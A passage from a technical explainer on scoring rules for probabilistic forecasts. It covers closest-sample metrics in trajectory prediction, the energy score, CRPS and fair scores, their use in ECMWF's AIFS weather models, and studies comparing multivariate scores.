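Another problem with minADE, when a scene contains several people, is that it usually picks the closest path separately for each person, even though each sample is a forecast for everyone at once. It takes each person's lowest average error across the samples and then averages over people. Weng and colleagues instead average the errors over people within each sample and then take the sample with the lowest average. With 20 samples and six people, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, ways to combine one path per person. The per-person metric reports the error of the best combination, though the model proposed only 20 of them.

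An example in Weng's supplement to *Joint Metrics Matter* shows how per-person scoring mixes samples. The errors for two pedestrians are 0.85 and 1.62 metres in one sample from a model called MemoNet, and 1.31 and 0.26 metres in another. Choosing the lower error for each pedestrian gives an average of 0.56 metres, but the better of the two samples averages 0.79. Across ETH/UCY, MemoNet had the lowest per-person error of nine models, at 0.219 metres, but ranked fifth on joint error, at 0.428 metres. The gap was widest in the most crowded scene, with about 26 people per sequence, where MemoNet's per-person error was 0.244 metres and its joint error was 0.686 metres.

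Weng and colleagues also added the joint error to the training loss of another model, AgentFormer. This improved its joint error from 0.384 to 0.357 metres but worsened its per-person error from 0.233 to 0.245. The joint metric is better for judging whether people in a forecast move sensibly together, but it is still improper because it scores only the closest sample. A joint forecast also has many more dimensions than a single path, so with only 20 samples the metric probably favours forecasts that are too narrow.

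A forecast can also get a good closest-path score while including paths that no driver would take. *CRITERIA* (Chen, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli, 2023) shows pairs of forecasts with equal minFDE in which only one includes inadmissible paths. In the paper, a path is admissible if it stays within the drivable area, ends pointing within 90 degrees of the lane's direction, and has an acceleration between −2 and 1.47 metres per second squared. Among five models on the original Argoverse data, HiVT had the best minFDE (0.96 metres) but the lowest share of admissible paths (81.2%), while TNT had the worst minFDE (1.73 metres) and the highest share (86.1%). These shares give extra weight to difficult scenes, and in easy scenes HiVT had the highest share of the five. The acceleration limits describe normal driving, so a correct forecast of emergency braking would fail the test.

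The flaw in averaging all the errors also matters in practice, as wildlife forecasts show. *MOVEBENCH* (Kay, Bar and colleagues, 2026) uses 2.6 million GPS positions from more than 800 animals of 110 species. Models forecast where an animal will be after an hour, 12 hours, a day and a week. Predicting that the animal does not move scored best on average distance, whereas the energy score favoured forecasts that spread probability over the places where the animal might go.

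It also showed differences that matter to ecologists. A neural network called deepSSF did best on later movements of animals in its training data, but did worse than a simple random walk on new animals. A forecast that ignores the animal's surroundings would have beaten both on average distance. Kay and colleagues did not test minADE or minFDE, so their results are evidence against average distance but don't show how the closest-sample metrics would have ranked these models.

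### Choosing representative paths

There is a good case for the closest distance when a planner needs a chosen set of futures rather than random draws. A planner with time to consider only six futures might ask for the six that best represent what could happen. Six random draws would include near-duplicates and could miss the right turn by chance. Distelzweig, Kosman and colleagues (2024), in *Motion Forecasting via Model-Based Risk Minimization*, found that sampling by predicted probability can degrade performance when several models contribute paths, and proposed a different way to select them. The average distance from the outcome to the closest member of the chosen set is a natural loss for this problem, which is much like placing six fire stations close to likely fires.

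With this loss, honesty is once again the best policy. Let L(A, y) be the distance from the outcome y to the closest path in a set A of k paths. Let A_P be the set that has the lowest expected loss if outcomes follow the forecast P, and score the forecast by S(P, y) = L(A_P, y). Writing E_Q for the average over outcomes Y drawn from the true distribution Q, we have

S(Q, Q) = min_A E_Q[L(A, Y)] ≤ E_Q[L(A_P, Y)] = S(P, Q).

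The score is therefore proper. The proof requires only that the set is the best one under the model's own forecast, and it uses no property of distance.

Random draws do not meet that condition. Six draws from the true distribution are generally not the best set of six, so a model can score better by distorting its distribution until its draws look more like a well-chosen set. This is why flattening the forecast improved the score at the junction. If the model there can choose its guesses instead of drawing them at random, it needs only two, "left" and "right". One of them is always correct, so distortion would not improve the score.

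Any forecast that gives both turns some probability produces the same two guesses and the same perfect score, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. When outcomes are continuous, the best placement of the paths depends on more details of the forecast, so more forecast errors affect the score.

A chosen set of paths also cannot be read as a forecast. With many paths, the best set is more spread out than the real outcomes and follows the same flattened density as the best random draws. This is harmless if the planner treats the paths as representatives of the possible outcomes, but not if it counts them and concludes that a turn taken by three of the six paths has a probability of one half.

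The proof also assumes a given loss, which may differ from a planner's real loss. The planner has to act before it knows which path will turn out closest. If one of the six predicted paths cuts in front of the car, the car may brake unnecessarily, and minFDE does not penalize that false alarm. The closest distance measures how well a set of paths covers the possible futures, which is only part of what a planner needs to drive safely.

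### Deriving the paths from one forecast

Knoche and colleagues base an evaluation method on this argument. They train a model to predict a distribution, then derive from it the six paths that suit each metric. They started from DONUT, a leading model on Argoverse 2 trained with a winner-takes-all loss, and replaced that loss with the negative logarithm of the probability density at the recorded path. One version scores each path as a whole (Traj-NLL), and another scores each time step separately (Step-NLL).

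To derive paths for minFDE, they draw 3,000 endpoints from the model's forecast and treat them as possible outcomes. They place six endpoints at random and adjust them by gradient descent to reduce the average distance from each possible outcome to the closest of the six. They do this ten times from different starting positions and keep the set with the lowest average distance, without using the true outcome.

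For miss rate and soft mAP, they pick the sampled endpoint that would count as a hit for the largest share of the 3,000 possible outcomes, and use that share as its confidence. They then set aside the outcomes that endpoint covers and repeat until they have six endpoints. This greedy method is an approximation. The best choice for soft mAP depends on how predictions rank across the whole dataset, so the proof of propriety does not strictly apply to it. The proof holds for minFDE, apart from errors in sampling and optimisation.

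The table gives their results on Waymo's validation data, all using Laplace distributions. "Direct" refers to the six paths the model outputs itself, and "derived" refers to the paths chosen for each metric from the model's forecast.

| Training | minFDE, direct (m) | minFDE, derived (m) | Soft mAP, direct | Soft mAP, derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 1.052 | 1.082 | 0.343 | 0.476 |
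| Traj-NLL | 1.087 | 1.037 | 0.340 | 0.492 |
| Step-NLL | 1.224 | 1.020 | 0.360 | 0.508 |

On direct paths, the model trained with winner-takes-all has the best minFDE and the one trained with Step-NLL has the worst. On derived paths, the order reverses, and the Step-NLL model beats even the direct paths of the winner-takes-all model, which was trained for the metric. The winner-takes-all model's minFDE is worse on derived paths than on direct ones, which suggests that its forecast misstates the real uncertainty. In one scene, it put all its components on going straight and turning right, then widened them to allow for a possible left turn.

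With a more flexible family of distributions, the Step-NLL model had a minFDE of 1.030 metres on the test data, compared with 1.050 metres for the best earlier method in the comparison. Paths derived from the same model for windows had a soft mAP of 0.502 and a miss rate of 9.0%, compared with 0.480 and 10.8% for the best earlier results.

The same procedure exposed a poor forecast in QCNet, another model designed for Argoverse 2. QCNet's direct paths did not reveal the problem, but deriving the paths raised minFDE from 1.34 to 2.96 metres in one version. Knoche and colleagues attribute this to QCNet aligning its uncertainty with the car's last observed direction, which is the wrong direction on bends. To compensate, the model makes its uncertainty too wide, so the derived endpoints spread out too.

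The score tests the forecast only if everyone derives the paths in the same way. An earlier model, HOME, also predicted a distribution of endpoints and then chose paths from it, but its designers used a window radius of 1.8 metres instead of the benchmark's 2 because this lowered their miss rate. Knoche and colleagues therefore want the derivation to be part of the evaluation, with the benchmark's definitions and no tuning.

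Their method tests endpoints more thoroughly than whole paths. Waymo averages its metrics over positions at 3, 5 and 8 seconds, and they choose six endpoints separately for each time. Joining these endpoints can produce paths that no car could drive, so a planner could not use them. A model could also predict the right distribution at each time but link the positions wrongly, for example by making cars that start slowly finish far ahead. Applying the same idea to minADE would require samples of complete paths, which many current models cannot produce. The results come only from Waymo, and in preliminary tests on Argoverse 2 the Step-NLL model tended to overfit.

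## The energy score

Deriving six paths from a forecast tests how well the forecast serves one use. A scoring rule can also evaluate a model's random samples directly, without choosing among them or knowing their probabilities. Weather services have long scored forecasts this way for one quantity at a time, such as the temperature at an airport.

### One quantity at a time

Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x. For any threshold x, the outcome is either at most x or above it, so the Brier score applies. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds:

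CRPS(P, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome y is at most x, and 0 otherwise. The true distribution has the lowest expected Brier score at every threshold, and any other distribution does worse over some range of thresholds. The CRPS is therefore strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

A model that only produces samples does not give F, but the CRPS has a second form that does not need it:

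CRPS(P, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. To see that the two forms agree, note that the distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of thresholds lying between them. If the outcome is above a threshold, a draw falls on the other side of it with probability F. Two draws fall on opposite sides with probability 2F(1 − F). Subtracting half of the second from the first leaves F − F(1 − F) = F², which is the Brier penalty at that threshold. The same steps give (1 − F)² when the outcome is below it.

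Gneiting and Raftery point out that the CRPS has the same unit as the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. Meteorologists can therefore use a score in degrees to compare a single temperature forecast with a set of forecasts for the same situation, which they call an ensemble.

### From numbers to vectors

The energy score replaces the absolute difference with the distance between vectors:

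ES(P, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

The first term is the average distance from a sample to the outcome. Used alone, it rewards a model for making all its samples identical. The second term subtracts half the average distance between two samples, which reduces the penalty for samples that differ from one another.

In the junction example, we treat "left" and "right" as one unit apart. If the driver turns left, the first term is 1 − f, and subtracting the credit of f(1 − f) gives (1 − f)². This is the Brier score again, so the best forecast is f = 0.8.

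A Gaussian example shows how the two terms balance. Suppose the truth has standard deviation 1, and the forecast has the right centre and standard deviation s. The difference between a sample and the outcome has variance 1 + s², and the difference between two samples has variance 2s². The expected score is therefore

√(2/π) √(1 + s²) − s/√π.

| s | Average distance to outcome | Credit for spread | Expected score |
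|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.798 | 0 | 0.798 |
| 0.5 | 0.892 | 0.282 | 0.610 |
| 1 | 1.128 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| 2 | 1.784 | 1.128 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 2.523 | 1.693 | 0.831 |

The credit grows at a constant rate of 0.564 per unit of s. The average distance hardly rises at first, because a little spread adds little to the uncertainty already in the outcome. Its slope reaches 0.564 at s = 1, and beyond that point more spread increases the distance faster than the credit. A forecast with no spread, placed at the centre, scores the same as one whose spread is 2.83 times the correct width.

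In d dimensions, with the same spread in every direction, both terms grow by the same factor, so the best s is still 1, unlike under closest-sample scoring.

### Why only the true distribution wins

Suppose outcomes Y follow the distribution Q. The expected score of a forecast P exceeds the expected score of the truth by

S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q) = E‖X − Y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖ − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖.

Statisticians call twice this quantity the energy distance between P and Q. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that the name comes from a resemblance to potential energy in physics. Because the energy score is strictly proper, the energy distance is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are the same.

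Only the true distribution achieves the best expected energy score, and one way to show this uses the CRPS. When two points are projected onto a line, the gap between their projections, averaged over all directions of the line, is proportional to the distance between the points. The energy score is therefore proportional to the CRPS of the projected forecast, averaged over all directions. The true distribution has the best expected CRPS in every direction, so a forecast that ties with it must match its projection onto every line. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, only the true distribution does.

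The argument requires E‖X‖ to be finite for both the forecasts and the truth. Some distributions have such heavy tails that the average distance between two draws is infinite, and the score then subtracts infinity from infinity. Real positions and temperatures are bounded, so this rarely matters in practice.

### Computing it from n samples

The evaluator measures the distance from each sample to the outcome and takes the average, then measures the distance between every pair of different samples and takes that average too. Subtracting half the second average from the first gives

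(1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − [1/(2n(n − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

The second sum counts each pair in both orders, so it has n(n − 1) terms. Each term has expectation E‖X − X′‖, so dividing the sum by 2n(n − 1) gives ½E‖X − X′‖ on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any n of at least 2, and more samples make it less noisy.

Suppose a model predicts three endpoints for a car, at (3, 0), (0, 4) and (−3, 0) in metres, and the car ends at (0, 0). The distances to the outcome are 3, 4 and 3, which average 3.33. The distances between pairs of predictions are 5, 5 and 6, which average 5.33. The estimated energy score is the first average minus half the second, or 3.33 − 2.67 ≈ 0.67 metres.

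Many programs divide the pair sum by 2n² instead. This averages over all n² ordered pairs, including each sample paired with itself at distance zero, so it understates the spread. In the example, the credit falls from 2.67 to 1.78 and the score rises to 1.56. Zhou and colleagues show that the expected score is too high by E‖X − X′‖/(2n).

When the forecast is the true distribution, the expected energy score is ½E‖X − X′‖, so the bias is exactly 1/n of the score. The bias adds 50% with two samples, 12.5% with eight and 2% with 50. Two perfect forecasters would therefore get scores about 10% apart if one used eight samples and the other used 50.

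The factor of one half is also easy to misplace. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) writes the CRPS with the pair sum divided by n(n − 1), which is correct if the sum counts each pair once. If it counts both orders, the credit for spread doubles, and in the Gaussian example the score improves without limit as the forecast widens.

### Fair scores

The 2n² form also changes which forecast wins. In the Gaussian example it multiplies the credit by a = 1 − 1/n, and the best-scoring spread becomes

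s = a / √(2 − a²).

Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* gives the forecast spread that gets the best expected CRPS when the true spread is 1. That spread is 0.38 with two samples, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight. With 50 samples, the formula gives 0.96. The ordinary form of the score therefore favours overconfident models, most strongly when samples are few.

Ferro calls a score fair if its average over both the random samples and the outcome is best when the samples come from the true distribution. This average is then a proper score for the distribution behind the samples. The energy score is fair in its 2n(n − 1) form but not in its 2n² form.

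No useful fair score exists for a single sample. Under any score, some fixed value has the best expected result, so a model that always outputs it does at least as well as one that samples from the true distribution, as with always guessing "left" at the junction. Two samples are enough to avoid this problem. With two guesses at the junction, the fair energy score is 1 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. This is the same as the best-of-two score, which is why best-of-two was strictly proper there. If there are three possible outcomes, all equally far apart, the fair energy score is ½ for two different wrong guesses and 1 for two identical wrong guesses, while the best-of-two score is 1 in both cases.

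The score is fair only if the samples are random draws. A forecaster who can choose the samples can score better by placing them deliberately, and Ferro notes that no score can give her a reason to submit random ones. He also shows that fair scores exist for only some kinds of dependence between samples. An evaluator should therefore draw the samples independently and keep any near-duplicates.

The ordinary form is also useful. Someone who receives only ten forecasts and gives each a 10% chance depends on the quality of those ten rather than of the distribution behind them. For this reason, the Python library scoringrules scores the set itself by default, according to its guide, *Ensemble forecasts*. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced a diffusion-based weather model, also used the ordinary CRPS. The model started its forecasts from a limited set of estimates of the current weather and had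 to reuse them to make more forecasts, so the fair formula would not have given the correct effect of a larger ensemble.

When ensembles are similar in size, the choice may not change the ranking. On two sets of seasonal rainfall forecasts, Ferro's correction lowered the CRPS from 51 to 49 millimetres per month for one set and from 42 to 39 for the other.

### Why one outcome is not enough

In the car example, a second model puts all three of its endpoints at (0, 1). When the car ends at (0, 0), this model scores 1.00 and the first model scores 0.67. If the car had ended one metre further on, at (0, 1), the second model would have scored 0 and the first 0.44. Neither result shows which model better describes the car's possible endpoints.

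A worse forecaster can even score better on most outcomes. In the Gaussian example, the forecast with s = 0.8 has a worse expected score than the honest one (0.570 against 0.564). Yet it scores better on about 54% of outcomes, calculated with Gneiting and Raftery's exact formula for the CRPS of a normal forecast. The narrower forecast gains a little when the outcome is near the centre and loses more when the outcome is far away. Averaging the scores therefore identifies the better forecaster in a case where counting wins would not.

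The energy score must be averaged over enough cases to tell two forecasters apart. For these two, the expected gap reaches twice its standard error after about 230 independent outcomes. If the rival forecast has no spread, four outcomes are enough. Both figures assume exact scores and independent outcomes. In a real test, estimating each score from a few samples adds noise, and successive days of weather or seconds of the same drive are far from independent, so more cases are needed.

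A score also means little on its own. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, stress that scoring rules are for comparing forecasts. Even the true distribution gets a positive expected energy score when the outcome is uncertain, and the score rises with the uncertainty. Models should therefore be compared on the same cases. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of a model's average score to that of a reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, though, the gain from exploiting this shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

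### Scores in current weather models

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses the CRPS both to check its forecasts and to train them. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe a neural network that learned from four decades of reconstructed weather. In each training step, they ran the network two or four times from the same starting state with different random noise, compared the results with the weather six hours later, and adjusted the network to lower the CRPS. Once trained, the network can produce any number of forecasts.

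With two forecasts per step, the ordinary CRPS would have trained the network to be far too confident. But under the fair CRPS, if every sample but one matches the outcome exactly, the remaining one can lie anywhere without changing the score, because its distance from the outcome adds equally to the first term and to the credit subtracted from it. Low-precision arithmetic makes such ties more likely. Lang and colleagues therefore used an "almost fair" mixture, with 95% of the weight on the fair form and 5% on the ordinary one. In the two-sample Gaussian example, the mixture scores best at a spread of 0.95, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary form.

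They compared 50 of the network's forecasts with 50 from ECMWF's physics-based model, over February to September 2024. The network was better by 5 to 20% for most quantities above the surface. A version called AIFS ENS went into operation on 1 July 2025, producing 51 forecasts at a time (ECMWF, 2025). In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson (2025) reported improvements of up to 25% over a full year, although the physics-based model was still better at forecasting wind speed 10 metres above the ground.

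AIFS ENS also spreads its forecasts too widely for many quantities above the surface, even though ECMWF trained it on an almost fair score. Lang and Magnusson suspect that the starting conditions are the cause. In operation, the forecasts begin from slightly different states that ECMWF designed for the physics-based model, which has larger errors. In training, they all began from the same state, so the loss never measured this extra spread. A proper score can correct only the distribution that the evaluator samples. ECMWF replaced the model with a second version on 12 May 2026. The new version's training loss scores broad and fine weather patterns separately, according to Clare, Hahner and colleagues in *Implementation of AIFS v2*.

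Other groups use the fair form for verification. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) uses it to compare ensembles of different sizes. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) reports the fair CRPS alongside the energy score, which also tests whether forecasts for different places and variables are consistent with each other.

The energy score can also be used as a training loss. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, trained the same network with three losses: the almost fair CRPS at each location, the fair energy score over the whole globe, and an energy score over small neighbourhoods with a weak global term. Outside the tropics, they found no noticeable difference in skill. In the tropics, the network trained with the neighbourhood loss did best, and the one trained with the global energy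 score did somewhat worse than the other two. The ranking was the same even when they verified the forecasts with the energy score instead of the CRPS. They used small models at low resolution, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

### Units, scaling and the choice of distance

Measuring every component in feet instead of metres multiplies all energy scores by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking. But when components have different units, changing one of the units can change the ranking. Suppose one forecaster always misses the temperature by 3 degrees and the air pressure by 1 hectopascal, while another misses by 1 degree and 2 hectopascals. Each gives a single forecast, so the energy score is the distance to the outcome, 3.16 for the first and 2.24 for the second, and the second forecaster ranks higher. With pressure in pascals, the pressure misses become 100 and 200,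 the temperature misses barely affect the scores, and the first forecaster ranks higher.

Both versions are strictly proper. Rescaling a component keeps distinct outcomes distinct, so the true distribution still has the best expected score. The scale only affects how heavily the score penalizes different errors in imperfect forecasts. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield avoided mixing units by computing a separate loss for each weather variable, but they still had to choose weights when adding the losses.

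Such weights can affect where a trained model does well. AIFS-CRPS weighted each level of the atmosphere in proportion to its air pressure, so the level at 100 hectopascals, about 16 kilometres up, counted a tenth as much as the level at 1,000. At that level and above, the network often did worse than the physics-based model. This weakness was more pronounced in the version without a minimum weight of 0.2, and in the AIFS-CRPS study, Lang and colleagues attribute it to the weighting.

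Evaluators commonly divide each component by its standard deviation in past data. They must fix these scales before seeing the forecasts. Dividing by the forecast's own spread would make the score improper. In the Gaussian example, the score at s = 3 would fall from 0.831 to 0.277, well below the honest forecast's 0.564.

The evaluator can also raise every distance to a power β. Gneiting and Raftery show that the score is strictly proper for any β between 0 and 2, provided E‖X‖^β is finite. A smaller β reduces the influence of extreme misses and admits distributions with heavier tails. At β = 2, the credit cancels the forecast's variance in the average squared distance. Only the error of the mean remains, so the score is proper but not strictly proper.

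Other distances need more care. Summing the absolute differences in each component gives the sum of the separate CRPS values, which is proper but ignores how the components vary together. The ordinary energy score accounts for this, though often weakly. Using the largest difference in any component keeps the score proper in two dimensions, but Gneiting and Raftery's conditions rule it out in three or more, where some false forecast has a better expected score than the truth. An evaluator who compares paths of three or more time steps by their largest deviation at any step therefore uses an improper score, even with the right formula and unlimited samples.

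## What the energy score misses and which scores complement it

Because the energy score is strictly proper, the true distribution has a better expected score than any other forecast, but the difference can be arbitrarily small. If the expected scores of two forecasters differ by δ, and the difference on a single outcome has standard deviation σ, it takes about 4σ²/δ² independent outcomes for the average difference to reach twice its standard error, so halving δ quadruples the data needed.

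The gap can be very small when a forecast is wrong only about how the components vary together. Suppose two neighbouring towns have the same average temperature, each town's temperature is normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the correlation between them is 0.8. One forecaster gives the true joint distribution. Another gives each town the right distribution but treats the towns as independent, so expects them to differ by more than a degree 48% of the time, when the true figure is 11%.

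Scoring each town separately with the CRPS cannot distinguish the two forecasters, because their forecasts for each town alone are identical. The expected energy score is 0.843 for the first and 0.868 for the second, which is 3% higher. Doubling the spread while keeping the right correlation would raise the score by 16%. The effect of the wrong correlation is small because the energy score averages over many directions, and the forecasts differ most along only one of them, the diagonal that measures the difference between the towns. The standard deviation along that diagonal is 0.45 in truth and 1 in the independent forecast.

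### Variogram, Dawid-Sebastiani and logarithmic scores

Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 to test dependence more directly. It compares the predicted and observed differences between pairs of components:

VS(P, y) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p − |yᵢ − yⱼ|^p)²,

where the evaluator chooses the power p and the weights wᵢⱼ. With p = 1, the true forecast for the two towns predicts an average difference of 0.50 degrees, and the independent forecast predicts 1.13. Counting the pair once, their expected scores are 0.15 and 0.53.

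The variogram score misses any error common to all components, because the error cancels when one component is subtracted from another. A forecast that is 5 degrees too warm in both towns gets the same score as one with no bias. The score also depends only on the average of each |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p, so many different distributions get the same expected score as the true one. It is therefore proper but not strictly proper. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) explains that weights that decrease with distance can make the score more sensitive, because distant places often have little dependence to test and mostly add noise.

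The Dawid-Sebastiani score uses the forecast's mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ:

DS(P, y) = log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

The first term penalises a large predicted spread, and the second measures the error relative to the spread predicted in the error's direction. For the two towns, the expected score is 0.98 for the true forecast and 2 for the independent one.

Forecasts with the same mean and covariance always tie. At the junction, cars end up 10 metres to the left with probability 0.8 and 10 metres to the right otherwise. A bell curve centred 6 metres to the left with a standard deviation of 8 metres gets the same score as the true distribution. The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate from few samples. When n is no larger than d, the estimated matrix has no inverse. With 100 Gaussian samples in 50 dimensions, the inverse exists, but the second term is about twice as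 large as it should be, even for a perfect forecast.

For a Gaussian forecast, the Dawid-Sebastiani score is twice the logarithmic score, apart from a constant. The logarithmic score is −log f(y), where f is the forecast's density and y is the outcome. It is strictly proper and takes account of every feature of the distribution, but it is infinite if the forecast gave the outcome zero density. It also requires a density, which many sample-generating models cannot supply.

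An evaluator can estimate the density by placing a smooth bump on each sample and averaging the bumps. The R package scoringRules does this for single quantities (Allen, 2023, *Weighted scoringRules*). The bumps widen the forecast, which favours models that are too narrow. A common rule of thumb gives each bump a width of n^(−1/(d+4)) standard deviations, for n samples in d dimensions. With 100 samples in ten dimensions, the width is 0.72 standard deviations, which makes the forecast look 23% wider than it is. Ziel and Berk (2019) warn in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* that such approximations get worse in higher dimensions and that the results depend heavily on the method chosen.

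### Kernel scores

The energy and variogram scores belong to a family called kernel scores. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, define them as

S(P, y) = E ρ(X, y) − ½ E ρ(X, X′) − ½ ρ(y, y),

where ρ measures how dissimilar two outputs are. For the score to be proper, ρ must be symmetric, and Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼρ(xᵢ, xⱼ) must never be positive when the numbers cᵢ sum to zero. Plain distance meets this condition and gives the energy score. The variogram score follows from taking ρ to be the weighted sum of squared differences between the two outputs' values of |xᵢ − xⱼ|^p. The Brier score and the CRPS are kernel scores too, but the logarithmic and Dawid-Sebastiani scores are not.

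Every kernel score can use the fair formula from the previous section, which averages only over pairs of different samples. This matters for the variogram score because putting a plain average of n samples inside the square adds a penalty that grows with the forecast's spread and shrinks only as 1/n.

Pic and colleagues show that any kernel score is a possibly infinite sum of squared errors. Each term compares the average value of some feature under the forecast with that feature's value in the outcome. Choosing a kernel therefore means choosing which features to compare and how much weight to give each.

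A Gaussian kernel, ρ(x, x′) = −exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), gives a strictly proper score even for distributions without a finite mean. But the kernel responds only to differences on about the scale of its width, which is 1 here. For two independent draws from a standard normal distribution in ten dimensions, the exponential averages 0.004. Nearly every pair of outputs then counts as equally dissimilar, and the score hardly varies between forecasts. An evaluator using this kernel has to match its width to the data before seeing the forecasts.

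### What the comparison studies found

Researchers disagree about how serious the energy score's weak response to errors in correlation is. The criticism goes back to a 2013 study by Pinson and Tastu, which found that even forecasting no correlation between two normal variables that were perfectly correlated changed the energy score by only 7%. Ziel and Berk repeated the experiment with 16,384 samples per forecast and 512 outcomes. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score rose by 5%, the variogram score by about 25% and the Dawid-Sebastiani score by about 175%.

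Ziel and Berk argue that these percentages are the wrong way to measure how well a score distinguishes forecasts. Adding a constant to a score changes every percentage but no ranking. The Dawid-Sebastiani score drops a constant from the logarithmic score, and restoring it would cut the 175% to about 36%. Ziel and Berk instead used the Diebold-Mariano statistic, which divides the average difference between two forecasters' scores by its standard error. When the true correlation was zero, the statistic for the energy score reached about 4 once the forecast correlation was −0.5 or lower, or 0.4 or higher. The thresholds were −0.4 and 0.4 for the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which suits normal data perfectly, and −0.5 and 0.6 for the variogram score. By this measure, the energy score is nearly as good as the Dawid-Sebastiani score, the best of the three.

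In another test, a household's electricity use peaks in exactly one of three morning hours, perhaps because someone takes a shower. One false forecast gives each hour the right distribution but lets the peaks occur independently, so 30% of mornings have no peak and 4% have three. The CRPS cannot detect this error. Another false forecast is a normal distribution with the right means and covariances, which the Dawid-Sebastiani score cannot distinguish from the truth. With 32 outcomes, the energy score distinguished the truth from all seven false forecasts in the test.

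The energy score needed about 1,000 samples to reach its full power against three of the false forecasts, and even 16,384 may have been too few for the two hardest. Fewer would probably be enough with a better estimate of the spread. Ziel and Berk compared each sample only with the next one in the list, which gives a noisier estimate than comparing all pairs of the same samples.

Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) judged the energy score less favourably in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*. They fitted eight forecasting models to daily exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, with eight series in each dataset. They then treated each model in turn as the truth, generated 5,000 outcomes per date from it, and scored all eight models on those outcomes. In the case they report in most detail, a false model beat the true one on about 31%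 of single outcomes under the variogram score with p = 0.5. This rate was around 40% under the energy score and the variogram score with p = 1, and between 50% and 54% under the variogram score with p = 2.

Wins on single outcomes are weak evidence about averages, so the results averaged over only 100 outcomes are more informative. In those, the energy score ranked several false models ahead of the true one in some periods, while the variogram scores with p = 0.5 and p = 1 mainly failed to distinguish the true model from its closest competitor. With p = 2, a few extreme outcomes dominated the average and made the rankings unreliable. Yet p = 2 also produced by far the largest relative gaps between models, with false models scoring on average 78 times as high as the true model, compared with 1.23 times for the energy score. This supports Ziel and Berk's point about percentages.

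Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues ran the widest test in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023). They built 19 kinds of forecast error and set the size of each so that the logarithmic score, given the exact densities, would detect it 80% of the time from 30 outcomes. They then measured how often other scores detected the same errors, allowing false alarms 5% of the time. For six of the errors, the table shows each score's detection rate at the best number of samples, averaged over the numbers of dimensions tested. The figures for the CRPS and the energy score use the better of two ways of computing each score.

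| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid-Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean too high in every component | 84% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
| Spread too small in every component | 57% | 61% | 78% | 31% |
| Correlation between all components missing | 9% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Correlation within pairs missing | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| Skewness missing | 33% | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| One cluster of outcomes missing | 9% | 10% | 8% | 7% |

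No score in the table did well on every test, and all of them nearly always failed to detect the missing cluster. The Dawid-Sebastiani score did best on correlations partly because the test data in those cases were Gaussian.

The number of samples mattered most when it was small relative to the number of dimensions. The CRPS and the energy score matched the logarithmic score at detecting an error in the mean in up to 32 dimensions with at least 1,024 samples. With fewer samples than dimensions, they detected the error less than 20% of the time and would have needed about 300 outcomes instead of 30. The energy score detected missing correlations half the time only in 16 dimensions and with at least 8,192 samples. The variogram score depended less on the number of samples, but both it and the energy score would have needed hundreds or thousands of outcomes to match the logarithmic score.

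The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different conditions. Ziel and Berk tested two to nine dimensions, mostly with thousands of samples and often with large errors. Marcotte and colleagues tested many more dimensions and errors barely detectable from 30 outcomes. Alexander and colleagues used realistic financial models that differ in several ways at once, and did not vary the number of samples per forecast. The energy score can therefore be adequate for two variables but poor for a hundred.

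Scores can detect large errors even in very high dimensions. Marcotte and colleagues trained a model on solar power data with 9,864 dimensions, treated its distribution as the truth, and altered it in three ways. They used 30 outcomes and 100 samples per forecast. The last column shows how much profit a plant operator would lose by relying on each altered forecast.

| Alteration | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Lost profit |
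|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing all correlations | 5% | 100% | 100% | 2.3% |
| Multiplying every value by 1.05 | 85% | 75% | 75% | 3.0% |
| Adding 0.05 to every value | 100% | 19% | 5% | 5.1% |

The energy score usually missed the costliest error, and the CRPS always caught it. An evaluator who used both would have found all three.

Published comparisons often use too little data for any of these scores. Marcotte and colleagues found that forecasting papers commonly use only seven outcomes to test on an electricity dataset with 8,880 dimensions, although the dataset covers 5,790 points in time. Testing on more of those points would take little extra effort.

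### Scores built from summaries

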